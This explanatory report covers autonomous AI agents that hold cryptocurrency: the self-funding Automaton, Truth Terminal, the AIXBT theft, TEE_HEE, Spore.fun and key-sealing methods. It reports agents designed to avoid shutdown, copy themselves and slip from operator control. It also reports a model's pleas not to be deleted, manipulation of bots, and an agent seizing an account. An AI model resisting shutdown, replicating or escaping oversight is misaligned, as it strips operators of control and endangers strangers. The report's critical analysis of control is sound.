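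The agent pays for computing with credits. When it has plenty, it uses a leading model. As they run down, it switches to a cheaper model, slows its heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. In the "critical" tier, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue. It stops when the credits reach zero. Conway Research describes this as death, though a person could presumably add credits and restart the program if its files survived.

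In *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an essay for the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, Christopher (2026) points out that none of Automaton's main parts was new. Developers already had agent wallets, the x402 payment protocol and the heartbeat, which another agent program, OpenClaw, had made popular. Each heartbeat costs money, and users who left an agent running overnight could wake to a large bill. Automaton makes the agent responsible for paying that bill.

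An automaton can also rewrite its own code, install tools and change its heartbeat schedule while it runs. The program logs every change, limits the rate of changes and blocks edits to a few protected files. If the agent has enough money, it can rent another virtual machine, fund a new wallet and write a genesis prompt for a "child", which must earn enough to cover its own costs. Parent and child can exchange messages, and Conway Research expects "selection pressure" to determine which lineages survive. In theory, Automaton therefore has most of the abilities that Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire in stages.

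### The written constitution

Every automaton has three laws, which it passes on to its children. The first forbids harming people physically, financially or psychologically, and tells the agent not to act if it is unsure whether an action would cause harm. This law overrides everything else, including the agent's own survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work that others voluntarily pay for. The third forbids deception and gives the agent's creator full rights to audit it, but says the agent owes nothing to strangers and should guard its reasoning and strategy against manipulation.

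*When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critique by the AI safety group COAI Research, argues that an agent short of money will not necessarily follow its rules, even if they are well written. In the documentation, an agent in the critical tier looks for "any path to revenue", yet the second law permits only honest work. The laws also rely on words such as "harm" and "genuine value", which a capable agent could interpret in its own favour. Wen says that some automatons have found profitable strategies on prediction markets, where one trader's gain is usually another's loss. The agent that stands to profit must judge whether a loss that someone freely risked counts as financial harm.

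The ban on editing the constitution may not be secure either. COAI Research points out that the program itself enforces the ban, and the agent can change most of that program. Even if the text stayed unchanged, the agent might learn to follow its wording in ways that defeat its purpose. The group wants outside monitoring, limits on what the agent can do and human approval for irreversible actions.

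COAI Research goes further and calls survival pressure one of the most reliable causes of misaligned behaviour. Its critique gives good reasons not to rely on the constitution, but it reports no test of an automaton, so it doesn't show how often an automaton would break the constitution.

### Who could switch off an automaton

Conway Research calls Automaton "sovereign" and says it needs no human operator. Hu and Rong define sovereignty more narrowly, to mean that no single party can in practice shut a system down, so an agent on a central cloud does not qualify.

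Automatons run on Conway Cloud, and Wen wrote in the documentation that he had bought more servers for it. He told his interviewers that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. So at least in those first days, the agents depended on a person's willingness to keep paying. Conway Cloud doesn't require a human account, but it still issues the access key and could presumably revoke it.

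The automatons' models come through the same service, Conway Cloud, which an article on the cryptocurrency exchange OKX describes as closed source and as the project's core commercial product. In February 2026 the documentation listed four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control access to the first three. Kimi is open-weight, so another host could run it if Conway Research withdrew it, but somebody would have to connect the automaton to that host.

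Copying does little to reduce this dependence. An automaton can copy itself on Conway Cloud without the identity checks that Allen and colleagues count as an obstacle, but parent and child then share a supplier, and both would stop if that supplier closed the service.

It is less clear how much power the person who launched the agent has over it. The constitution takes priority over the genesis prompt, and it gives the creator a right to inspect the agent but doesn't mention a right to command it. The creator's tools can show the agent's status and logs and send it money, but the documentation lists no command to stop it. If the agent runs on the creator's own computer, these limits matter little, because the creator can end the process and, unless the hardware is sealed, probably copy the private key. A creator may have less power over a child agent on Conway Cloud, because the child has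 its own wallet and gets its first instructions from its parent.

Some automatons might therefore escape their operator's control but remain under the control of their supplier, Conway Research. They would be less independent than "sovereign" suggests, but an operator who wanted to stop a harmful agent could still be unable to do so in time if Conway Research was slow to respond.

Supporters can reply that the dependence is temporary. Anyone may copy and change Automaton's code, and Qu and colleagues point to other model services and cloud companies that accept cryptocurrency. A developer could adapt an automaton to use several of them, but supporters would first have to build that version. Christopher also notes that it remained unverified whether even Conway Cloud could sell computing this way at any meaningful scale.

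Promoters of MoltBunker, another project from early 2026, make the bolder claim that agents can avoid shutdown by copying themselves onto its peer-to-peer network of encrypted machines, paying with the project's own token. The claim is doubtful because encryption doesn't stop a machine's owner from unplugging it. Such a network would protect an agent only if many unrelated owners kept it running, and the advertising isn't evidence that they do. The promoters also have a reason to exaggerate because they have a token to sell.

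### Is it safer to build these agents in public?

Wen acknowledges that self-supporting agents could waste users' money or game online platforms on a large scale, but he argues that it is better to develop them in the open, where a community can watch, than in private. This argument is stronger if somebody is going to build them anyway. The essay *on the loose*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that truly sovereign agents will eventually exist and that at least some will be rogue. If so, people might learn more safely from early, weak versions than from a capable one that appeared without warning.

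But Automaton is only partly open. Outsiders can read the original code, but each agent may rewrite its own copy, and only its creator has a right to audit the changes. Wen was vague about which strategies earned money, arguing that agents, like human traders, don't reveal what gives them an advantage. Under the third law, agents must also guard their strategy. A community can therefore follow the software's development without learning much about what thousands of running copies are doing. Because the code is public, anyone can also release a version without the constitution.

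Wen may have had a financial interest too. PANews, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that the people behind a token linked to the project claimed it passed part of its transaction fees to him, and that his indirect interactions with the token excited traders. This does not show that he took the money or that his safety argument was insincere.

Buterin answered Wen's announcement on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." In the post, which appears in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". He seems to mean that an AI would do more before people could correct it. For now, he wrote, the result is "slop" instead of solutions to people's problems. According to ForkLog, he also expects more powerful AI to increase the risk of an irreversible bad outcome for humanity,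 and wants developers to choose the direction of progress instead of speeding it up.

This objection is separate from his complaint that Automaton relies on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ending that reliance would answer the complaint but make the feedback problem worse.

Christopher reports that Nader Dabit, a software developer, defended the experiment by arguing that cryptocurrency has always advanced through people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. That is a reasonable defence of experiments whose harms fall on willing participants. It is less convincing for agents that copy themselves and deal with strangers, who have not agreed to take part.

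Christopher wants more such experiments, but in controlled settings, and suggests that Ethereum's developers provide a sandbox for them. Researchers could test there whether an agent that has nearly run out of credits breaks its constitution, without exposing the public to the result. They would learn less about how agents deal with real customers and fraudsters, which is much of what interests the builders.

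Another defence of self-supporting agents is that the market will restrain them, because an agent that harms its customers will lose them and run out of money. COAI Research replies that this protects people only while people are the customers. If agents traded mostly with one another, their income might be a poor measure of whether they served human needs. The group draws on the theory of gradual disempowerment, which holds that governments and companies serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and buyers, and may stop doing so once AI can replace them. Automaton is far from causing this, and COAI Research concedes that current versions probably cannot do serious harm.

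For more capable agents, it proposes limits on the money and computing power that any family of agents can control, independent checks on each child agent before it starts work, and a kill switch controlled by outside regulators. COAI Research itself warns that the kill switch is highly problematic for a free democracy. A government that could switch off any agent could do so because it disliked what the agent published, and the builders of neutral infrastructure want to make that impossible.

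## Truth Terminal and other AI personas that acquired crypto wealth

Truth Terminal, a chatbot persona on the social network X, grew rich because people sent it tokens, not by earning its own living as Wen wanted automatons to do. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain analysis company Arkham, treats the case as an early sign that programs will have "financial sovereignty" and might hire freelancers or pay for servers themselves. But a person, Andy Ayrey, took part at almost every stage, so how far the case supports Arkham's prediction depends on which steps he took.

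### Ayrey's experiment and Andreessen's bitcoin

Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to the technology news site The Information. In early 2024 he held long conversations with Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to see what it would write once coaxed out of its usual role as an assistant. He then set two copies of the model talking to each other and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. There were 9,000 of these conversations, according to a 2025 profile of Ayrey by the media company Pirate Wires. In one conversation, the models invented a mock religion about "goatse", an obscene image people used to shock one another on the early web.

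Next, Ayrey tried to create an AI version of himself. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that Ayrey started with Llama 70B, an open-weight model, and trained it further on about 500 megabytes of text. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to the times Claude had refused him something, such as a crude joke. The resulting model wrote like a teenage troll and kept returning to the goatse religion. It also produced pleas not to be deleted and talk of getting onto other computers. Ayrey's conversations with Claude had dwelt on consciousness and self-awareness, so these remarks are weak evidence that the model had aims of its own. It also had little means of pursuing any such aims because, as the newsletter brainwormsusa points out, it could do almost nothing except generate text.

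By July 2024 Ayrey had given the model an account on X. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of its first few dozen followers. He began bantering with it publicly and asked whether it would accept a grant. The Daily Dot reports that the account replied with a list: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000.

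International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the payment and that a Coinbase employee offered to help the bot set up a secure wallet. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the money had gone "to the bot—or to Ayrey". Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets, with no sign that the model was involved. The model had written the appeal, but Andreessen decided to pay, and some person, presumably Ayrey or a helper, handled the money.

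Andreessen later said on his podcast that he found the project "hilarious", and The Information describes his gift as an apparent attempt to fund Ayrey's work. He could have made the gift for those reasons without believing that software can own anything.

### A token that a stranger made

Over the next three months the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus and promised to continue until it existed. On 10 October somebody launched a token of the same name (GOAT) on pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call this person an anonymous developer. They also trace the token back to the grant, which they believe gave the bot the ambition to have one. Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection with it, according to Arkham.

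Truth Terminal's account endorsed GOAT immediately. The Information reports that Ayrey had not prompted the endorsement, and compares the account's posts to a high-pressure stock salesman's patter. Within ten days, GOAT's market capitalisation (the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) passed $500 million.

A user on X asked Truth Terminal for a Solana address, and the account posted one. The model could not simply have invented it, because a usable address has to come from a private key. Arkham says at one point that the bot created the wallet, but acknowledges elsewhere that it relied on people to do this. Users then sent the address 1.93 million GOAT as gifts, worth about $635,000 in mid-October.

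People then sent Truth Terminal many other tokens. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* (2024) counts more than 300 kinds, most with no real value, and explains that the senders were advertising. Thousands of traders were watching the bot's address, so someone could show them a new memecoin by sending some to it. These gifts cost the senders little because they had often created the tokens themselves.

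The largest holding at that point originated in the conversations between the two Claude models, not in Truth Terminal's own posts. Fans searched those conversations and found one in which a character called Tim proposes a token named SCOOP and asks for half of the supply. Somebody created SCOOP and sent the requested share to Truth Terminal's wallet. The share was worth over $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million by the time Blockworks published its article. Truth Terminal still could not sign transactions, so it could not sell or refuse the tokens.

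### A typing error, and who was writing

On 20 October the account posted about "grouops of meditating monks". Followers who had never seen an AI misspell a word concluded that a person was writing the posts, and many sold their GOAT. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that the token fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. At those prices, the value of the 1.93 million GOAT sent to the wallet would have dropped from roughly $1 million to $400,000, then risen to $750,000.

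Ayrey said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read X in one session, because it began to imitate the posts. This is plausible, since a language model continues text in the style of what came before, and posts on X contain many mistakes. The misspelling was therefore poor evidence of a human author, but the followers had no better evidence either way. TEE_HEE's makers wanted to solve this problem with sealed hardware.

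In response to the panic, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would not change its holdings until there was a transparent process for deciding. He also disclosed that he owned 1.25 million GOAT himself, then worth about $490,000. In the statement reproduced in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said that other people had given him these tokens and that he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked and "it's not fair".

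Ayrey insisted that the model wrote all its own posts and that he did not put messages into its prompts. But Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* notes that he approved posts before they appeared. He told Agnew that he chose among branches of the model's output and steered towards the ones he found novel. Both accounts can be true, because he could have had a great deal of influence over the posts by selecting them, without writing any himself.

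If a model mentions a token in 5% of its drafts, the chance that at least one draft in a batch of twenty mentions it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Someone who picked one draft from each batch could make the token a regular subject without writing anything. There is no sign that Ayrey promoted GOAT this way, and he had reason to avoid suspicion. But he decided what the public saw while owning a large amount of the token it affected, so the followers' worry was reasonable, even though the typo was a bad reason for it.

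### Traders who steered the bot

Outsiders could influence the posts too. On 23 October Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered Truth Terminal a wallet of its own. Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* reports that the account replied by asking Armstrong what species "Russell" was. Russell is the name of Armstrong's dog and was also the name of a memecoin.

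According to CoinDesk (2024), somebody had been spamming the bot with the word. A trader who examined the blockchain found that one address had bought a large amount of RUSSELL 92 seconds before the post and sold 92 seconds after it, once the price had jumped. The trader wondered how the buyer could have known the post was coming. The buyer could have had inside knowledge, but someone who had spent hours feeding the word to the bot could also have bought in the hope that the bot would soon repeat it.

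Ayrey told Pirate Wires that people promoting their tokens were besieging Truth Terminal's account, and that it once posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw it into a bath with a microwave. Meanwhile, a hacker took over Ayrey's X account. Ayrey described the hacker as an Australian who cheated people with worthless tokens and lost the money in online casinos. The hacker did not need the key to Truth Terminal's wallet to profit from worthless tokens, because a large audience that trusts an account will buy what it recommends.

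Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the bot's contact with cryptocurrency promoters, and he said he does not let it post some material. People had learned to manipulate Truth Terminal, but because it had no access to the wallet, they could not trick it into spending tokens.

### The foundation and the Fartcoin sale

GOAT's market capitalisation eventually reached $1.3 billion. Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by Truth Terminal's posts, reached $2.4 billion in January 2025. Its supporters had also sent tokens to the wallet, and by then Ayrey was responsible for a fortune he had said was not his to spend.

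That month he announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) says the foundation's aims include protecting Truth Terminal from outside interference and giving it legal and technical support. Ayrey called the arrangement a short-term solution and said he wanted Truth Terminal to eventually become an autonomous entity. For now, the foundation lets the bot enter into contracts only with the help of human custodians.

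Ayrey and a financial committee had discussed in early January how to raise money without pushing down the price of the tokens. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer and completed the sale on 21 January. The sale was "over the counter", meaning directly between the two sides instead of on an exchange. The buyer promised not to resell in a way that would disturb the market, or, in Ayrey's words, to see that the tokens were "held responsibly" (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*).

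The buyer received 15 million Fartcoin, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025). The tokens would have been worth nearly $22 million at the market price two days later, though buyers who accept limits on resale can usually demand a discount. The foundation spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT. Ayrey said it could also afford to hire a team, award grants and buy graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

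Vasileva also writes that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on the assets' paper value. Software has no legal personality, so until the lawyers found another arrangement, tax authorities might well have treated the bot's fortune as Ayrey's.

After the sale, the wallet held more than 500 kinds of memecoin, worth $43 million on paper. Donated BORI tokens made up over $25 million of this, and the remaining Fartcoin about $7.4 million. The wallet also held roughly 5 million GOAT, about 0.5% of the supply, up from 1.93 million in October. Vasileva warned that the foundation could not sell most of the collection without destroying the tokens' prices. Memecoins can lose half their value in a day, so these January 2025 figures are a poor guide to the value of the foundation's holdings in late 2026.

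### AIXBT's missing ether

Truth Terminal's posts could affect market prices, but they could not transfer funds. AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency prices, had a more direct connection to a wallet. It runs on Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching AI personas with their own tokens, and people who hold enough AIXBT tokens can use the bot's market analysis.

AIXBT also made money from attention, though through trading fees instead of gifts. After an exchange with users on X, it launched a memecoin called CHAOS through Simulacrum, a service that turns plain-language instructions into blockchain transactions. AMBCrypto quotes an onlooker who congratulated one of the users: "damn you got aixbt to launch a token." It also cites a trader who put AIXBT's earnings from CHAOS at over $200,000. Simulacrum gives a token's creator half of the trading fees, so if the trader was quoting total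 fees, AIXBT's share was closer to $100,000.

On 18 March 2025, someone took about 55 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $100,000, from one of the AIXBT bot's wallets. The bot and its maintainer gave different explanations for the loss.

Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes a post from AIXBT's account saying that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". The maintainer, known as 0rxbt, denied that anybody had tricked the agent and said that an intruder had got into the dashboard the team used to control AIXBT and queued two malicious replies, which caused the transfer. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) suggested that the attacker had both coaxed the bot through social media posts and gained control of part of its systems, but noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation.

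Later records did not settle the matter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* describes two fraudulent prompts that the intruder queued in the dashboard, telling the agent to transfer the money. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) likewise describes both unauthorised access and malicious prompts.

Whether the intruder queued "replies" or "prompts" determines whether AIXBT's model failed too. If the intruder queued finished replies for the account to post, the model made no decision, and the theft resembles any other in which a criminal steals an administrator's login. If the intruder queued prompts, the model followed them, so both the model and the dashboard failed.

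Sources differ on the wallet's name, which may help explain the theft. AIXBT called it the "simu wallet", which The Block took to mean a simulation wallet for model portfolios. The AI Incident Database calls it the Simulacrum wallet. If the database is right, a reply from AIXBT's account could have been the instruction to pay, just as a post had been enough to launch CHAOS. The maintainer's version would then explain the theft without anyone having persuaded the model.

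The maintainer's version is also more credible than the bot's. A language model wrote AIXBT's post and may have had no reliable record of what happened, and the account also put the loss at only 30 ether. But the maintainer had a motive to blame the dashboard, because investors might abandon an agent that strangers could persuade to give away its money. AIXBT's token fell by more than 21% that day.

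On either account, people had kept control of the system. After the theft, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved the keys, which it could not have done without access to the keys. The same access had given the thief a way in. This is one of the better arguments for sealing keys away from operators, as some builders want to do, although a sealed key would not have helped if the model had approved the payment.

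### Luna's tips

Luna, another Virtuals Protocol persona, is a virtual pop idol that livestreams on TikTok. Its developers went furthest in letting a model spend. According to Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research company, Virtuals Protocol added a function that let Luna trade tokens and hand out its own token, LUNA. In one campaign, it sent LUNA to people who put a wallet address in their X profiles.

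Solana Compass, a guide to the Solana blockchain, dates the change to 21 October 2024, when an upgrade allowed Luna to post, reply and distribute tokens without human review. Five days later, Luna began tipping people who responded to its posts. It also used its wallet to fund a drawing competition and to commission artwork.

Luna's model apparently chose whom to pay, which Truth Terminal's model could never do. Strangers sent tokens to Truth Terminal to reach its existing audience. Luna instead gave tokens away to build an audience, as a company might with a marketing budget. This cost little because much of what it gave away was a token made for the project.

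Luna could spend without a person approving each payment, which is the weakest of the three meanings of "outside operator control". Its developers at Virtuals Protocol had enabled this function and could presumably disable it, and automatic tipping does not show that Luna had sole control of its wallet. Truth Terminal was much richer and more famous, but it did not spend without a person's approval.

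### Persuasion without keys

Truth Terminal attracted a fortune while it had no access to a wallet, which shows that an AI can attract resources without access to cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels treat the two as virtually the same. An AI persona can bring in money simply by being entertaining, as long as a person is ready to receive it. A developer who tests only whether a model can operate a wallet would therefore miss one way it can attract funds.

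Holding the keys may not have kept Ayrey in charge. He told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him, through its humour, "to take actions on its behalf", and a model that can persuade the keyholder may not need the key. The foundation can buy processors for Truth Terminal and plans to support its "self-improvement". Marino and Juels fear that an agent would make similar purchases for itself.

The objection has some force, but Ayrey did not simply obey the model. He filtered its posts, refused to trade for months and set up a committee before selling. Pirate Wires reports that the model repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money. If it had been able to operate a wallet, it might have sent the money in the first such conversation, or sent it to anyone else who asked. Because people held the keys, they could decide whether to act on its offers.

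It is also unclear how many other personas could do the same. Truth Terminal had a famous patron and a joke that suited memecoin traders, and it was early. Blockworks says Solana has millions of memecoins, almost all of them half-baked attempts to exploit some passing event. GOAT stood out because of the story that AI agents had spent months bringing it about, and the next persona to tell that story would be less novel.

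An audience might be more useful than tokens to an agent that had to survive its operator's attempt to stop it. Ayrey could have emptied Truth Terminal's wallet in minutes, but he could not have prevented its quarter of a million followers from sending money to a new address. The followers would still have needed someone to run the model and a reason to believe that the address belonged to it. If one person again held the key, donors would have to trust that person as they had trusted Ayrey.

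## Can an agent hold keys that no person can reach?

Truth Terminal's donors had to trust Ayrey because people held the keys to its wallet. A program can avoid the need for such trust by creating a private key inside a sealed part of a processor and never revealing it. This works within limits, but it protects only the key. Most agents that handle money are set up to leave people much more control.

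### Accounts that a company can block

On 11 June 2026 Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT trade and pay on a customer's behalf. Customers connect an existing Coinbase account, so the exchange has already had to identify the person behind the agent (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The agent never sees a private key and can only send requests, which the exchange decides whether to carry out.

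A customer can give the agent a separate portfolio and hide the rest of the account from it. At the launch, Coinbase compared this to "giving a gift card rather than handing over your bank account". Coinbase later added adjustable spending limits, and by December 2026 a customer could cap each order and the total over any 24 hours. A cap of zero paused all the agent's orders. Coinbase enforces the caps on its own servers, where the agent cannot change them. This is useful because models make mistakes, and Coinbase warns that weaker ones may order the wrong product.

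The caps apply only if the customer sets them, and they don't cover every kind of transaction. The agent cannot withdraw money from the account except to pay approved data suppliers up to five dollars in stablecoins at a time. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce a total research budget that a customer writes into the agent's instructions. An agent that ignored the budget might make many small payments, but it could not rent a server or fund a new wallet this way. The customer can revoke the agent's access at any time.

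Custodial wallets for developers work similarly, because the company that runs the wallet signs only payments that fit the customer's rules. *Governance by Design* (2026), a study of institutions for large groups of agents, describes wallets from the company Privy, which can enforce spending limits, lists of approved recipients and compulsory delays. Some wallet services are stricter. Base, a blockchain network, offers a connection that lets an assistant propose payments, but a person must approve each one.

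An agent's permission to sign can also expire. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud company, describes a set-up in which a customer authorises an agent to sign for between 7 and 90 days and can revoke the permission sooner. This protects against an operator's absence as well as an agent's mistakes. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* imagines an agent that keeps trading after its operator dies, because nothing on a blockchain shows whether an inactive owner has died. If a person had to renew the agent's permission under the same limits, within three months it would lose the ability to spend.

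### Shared keys and single keys

A multi-signature wallet releases money only when enough of its fixed set of keys have signed, so no single company has to hold the money. Suppose a wallet has n keys and needs m signatures, and people hold p of the keys while the agent holds the rest. The people can spend without the agent if p ≥ m, and they can block the agent if n − p < m. If the wallet needs two signatures out of three and the agent has one key, the two people with the other keys can spend without the agent and block it from spending. If the agent has two keys, it can spend alone, and the person with the third key can neither spend alone nor stop the agent.

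This arithmetic assumes that different parties control the keys. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* warns that an attacker could create several seemingly independent agents and use them to outvote the others. Human signers are vulnerable too, because an attacker who can manipulate an agent might make it propose harmless payments until people approve them without looking, and then propose a harmful one.

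A plain key on the operator's server has none of these safeguards. Nobody can cancel one copy and leave another working, so an operator who suspects a leak has to move the money to a new address before a thief takes it. The operator has at least as much power over this wallet as over an exchange account, but no company can step in if the agent spends the money badly.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* recommends keeping the main key away from the agent. The agent can instead use a session key, a temporary key with narrow powers, and ask a person through a separate channel when it needs to spend more.

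### How a sealed program makes its own key

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. According to *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on institutions for economies of agents, the hardware checks the program's code before it starts, keeps outsiders from reading its memory while it runs, protects the channels that bring in data, and encrypts anything the program saves.

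An agent's developer can use a TEE to create a wallet in five steps:

1. The developer publishes the program and loads it onto a machine with a suitable chip. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single line.
2. The program generates a random private key in its protected memory and computes the matching public key and address. It contains no instruction to reveal the private key.
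3. The program passes the public key to the chip. The chip issues a certificate containing that key, the hash and details of the hardware's security version, with a digital signature that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer.
4. An outsider checks the signature, builds the program from the published code and compares its hash with the one in the certificate. If they match, this program produced that public key on a genuine chip.
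5. The outsider reads the code to make sure that it has no back door.

The last step matters because a certificate identifies a program without showing that the program is any good. The same limit applies to the information a program uses. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a program fetches a weather report, and trusted hardware can prove which website the report came from but not whether it is accurate.

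### TEE_HEE's week of exclusive control

The chatbot TEE_HEE went live on 29 October 2024, according to *truth of AI Agent* by Phala, which supplied the software for the sealed machine. Its developers came from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, and wanted to prove that no person wrote its posts. Their program generated an Ethereum wallet's key inside an Intel chip and posted on X every thirty minutes.

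Taking over the X account was harder than creating the wallet, because people already knew the account's password. Nous Research explains that the developers gave the program the logins for the X account and an email account. The program replaced both passwords with ones it had generated, then removed the other ways into the X account, such as linked phone numbers and open sessions. It obtained a certificate that included the account's name only after changing the password, so the certificate was evidence that the program had taken control of the account.

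Outsiders could check most of this, but not all. Phala acknowledged that nobody could yet rebuild the system software exactly from its source. The file that specified which program to run also contained secret access codes, so the developers could not publish it. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that the hidden file named the right program, but it did not show all of the file's other settings.

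The language model also ran outside the seal, through a service called OpenRouter, which Nous Research says it trusted to run the model faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have changed TEE_HEE's words without affecting the certificate, so the proof that no person wrote the posts was incomplete.

The program's exclusive control of the X account was also meant to be temporary. On 5 November 2024, seven days after the launch, it was supposed to print the login details in a log so that the administrators could recover the account or give it to another AI. Yet the Nous Research code repository lists an irreversible transfer of control among the requirements for true autonomy. Neither Nous Research nor Phala records whether the release happened. The developers updated the public code on 7 November, but that does not show who had the password by then. The planned release apparently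 covered only the X account, leaving the wallet's private key inside the chip.

Marlin's *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* describes a more permanent arrangement, in which a sealed service takes over an X account and the original user can never recover it.

### Spore.fun's fourteen agents

On 25 December 2024, Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched Spore.fun, which set a family of sealed agents competing with one another. Each agent creates its own X login inside a TEE, launches a memecoin and uses the proceeds to rent computing from Phala. If the token's market value reaches $500,000, the agent may produce offspring with small random changes, for example in how often they post. If it doesn't reach that target within a set period, such as two weeks, the rules require the agent to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common fund.

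Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, studied the experiment from January to April 2025. They analysed more than 17,000 posts by the original agent, traced its family's activity on the Solana blockchain and held two interviews with core developers. They count thirteen descendants: two in the first set of offspring, then six, four and one.

By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held $114,072 and its token had a market value of $1.1 million. The balance leaves out what the agents had already spent on computing and what traders had lost, so it doesn't measure profit. The study gives no equivalent figures for the thirteen descendants.

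People influenced the results throughout. Traders rushed to buy the tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they appeared, so early success had little to do with what the agents did. Other traders wiped out one generation by running bots, known as snipers, that watched for new launches and bought the cheapest tokens before anyone else could.

The developers responded with a patch that spread money across seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that it hurt them too. A later version tried launches one at a time, abandoned any with suspicious early trading and announced the token's address only once the buying looked genuine. Spore.fun's creed is that "AI must be created only by AI", and its agents launched their own offspring, but people had to redesign the launches before the offspring could survive.

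Adam and Eve ran identical code but reacted differently when a developer proposed adding suggestions from the community to their offspring. Adam's account rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Hu and Rong call this emergent self-determination and attribute it to the agents' different experiences. Chance could also explain it, since two copies of a language model can answer the same question differently and this was a single pair. A person, Tong, then made the difference last by drawing up separate rules for the two lineages.

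Hu and Rong also write that the developers' kill switch could end any agent "at will". Such a switch would give the developers much more power than one that works only by a fixed rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the later claim in *Sovereign Agents* that the developers cannot terminate the agents.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites Spore.fun as evidence that some agents can already fund themselves and persist without anyone's permission. The experiment shows that sealed agents can hold wallets, launch tokens and reproduce, but it is poor evidence of persistence because thirteen of the fourteen agents were gone within five months.

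### Who can still act on a sealed agent

The owner of the machine can cut the power, as TEE_HEE's makers acknowledged.

The chip maker mainly has power over whether other people trust the agent. TEE_HEE's certificate depends on Intel's signature. If Intel declared that version of the hardware insecure, outsiders would have little reason to rely on the certificate, but the program could still run and sign payments. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle do more damage by certifying a machine that was not sealed.

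Whoever can update the code can change what the agent does, and might be able to make it hand over its key. So a careful outsider would check both what the current version does and who can approve a new one. A program can also release its secrets without being changed, as TEE_HEE's was designed to do after a week.

The platforms an agent uses can also restrict it. Hu and Rong report that X limits every account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. In April 2025, X also introduced a policy against "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour. *Seers X AI agent*, a discussion on a developers' forum, describes how X took down an agent built with a TEE. The agent's developer was not sure which rule it had broken.

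*Agent Inheritance Protocol* acknowledges that outsiders would still have some power over an agent whose owner had died. It compares such agents to invasive species, which people cannot eradicate but can keep out of particular places. Websites could remove the agents, stablecoin issuers could freeze their money, and suppliers of outside data could refuse to serve them.

### Keeping the key secret and keeping the agent running

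Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, which keeps information secret, from availability, which keeps a service running. TEEs can provide confidentiality. Blockchains are good at availability but do not keep secrets by themselves. Nobody can therefore close the blockchain account of an agent that runs in a TEE on one machine, but anyone who can unplug the machine can stop the agent's program.

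Extra copies of the key reduce the risk that a broken machine will strand the money, but they give thieves more targets. Suppose that each sealed machine has a 10% chance of failing permanently within a year, and a 2% chance that somebody extracts its secrets. An agent could store its key in three ways:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Whole key on one machine | 10% | 2% |
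| Whole key on each of three machines | 0.1³ = 0.1% | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% |
| Key split among three machines, any two of which can sign | 2.8% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key is better on both counts than using one machine. But these invented figures depend on the machines being independent, and a flaw in a chip's design could expose all three at once. The operator could also stop all three if they were in the same building, so the agent would need hosts elsewhere, perhaps from a decentralized compute market.

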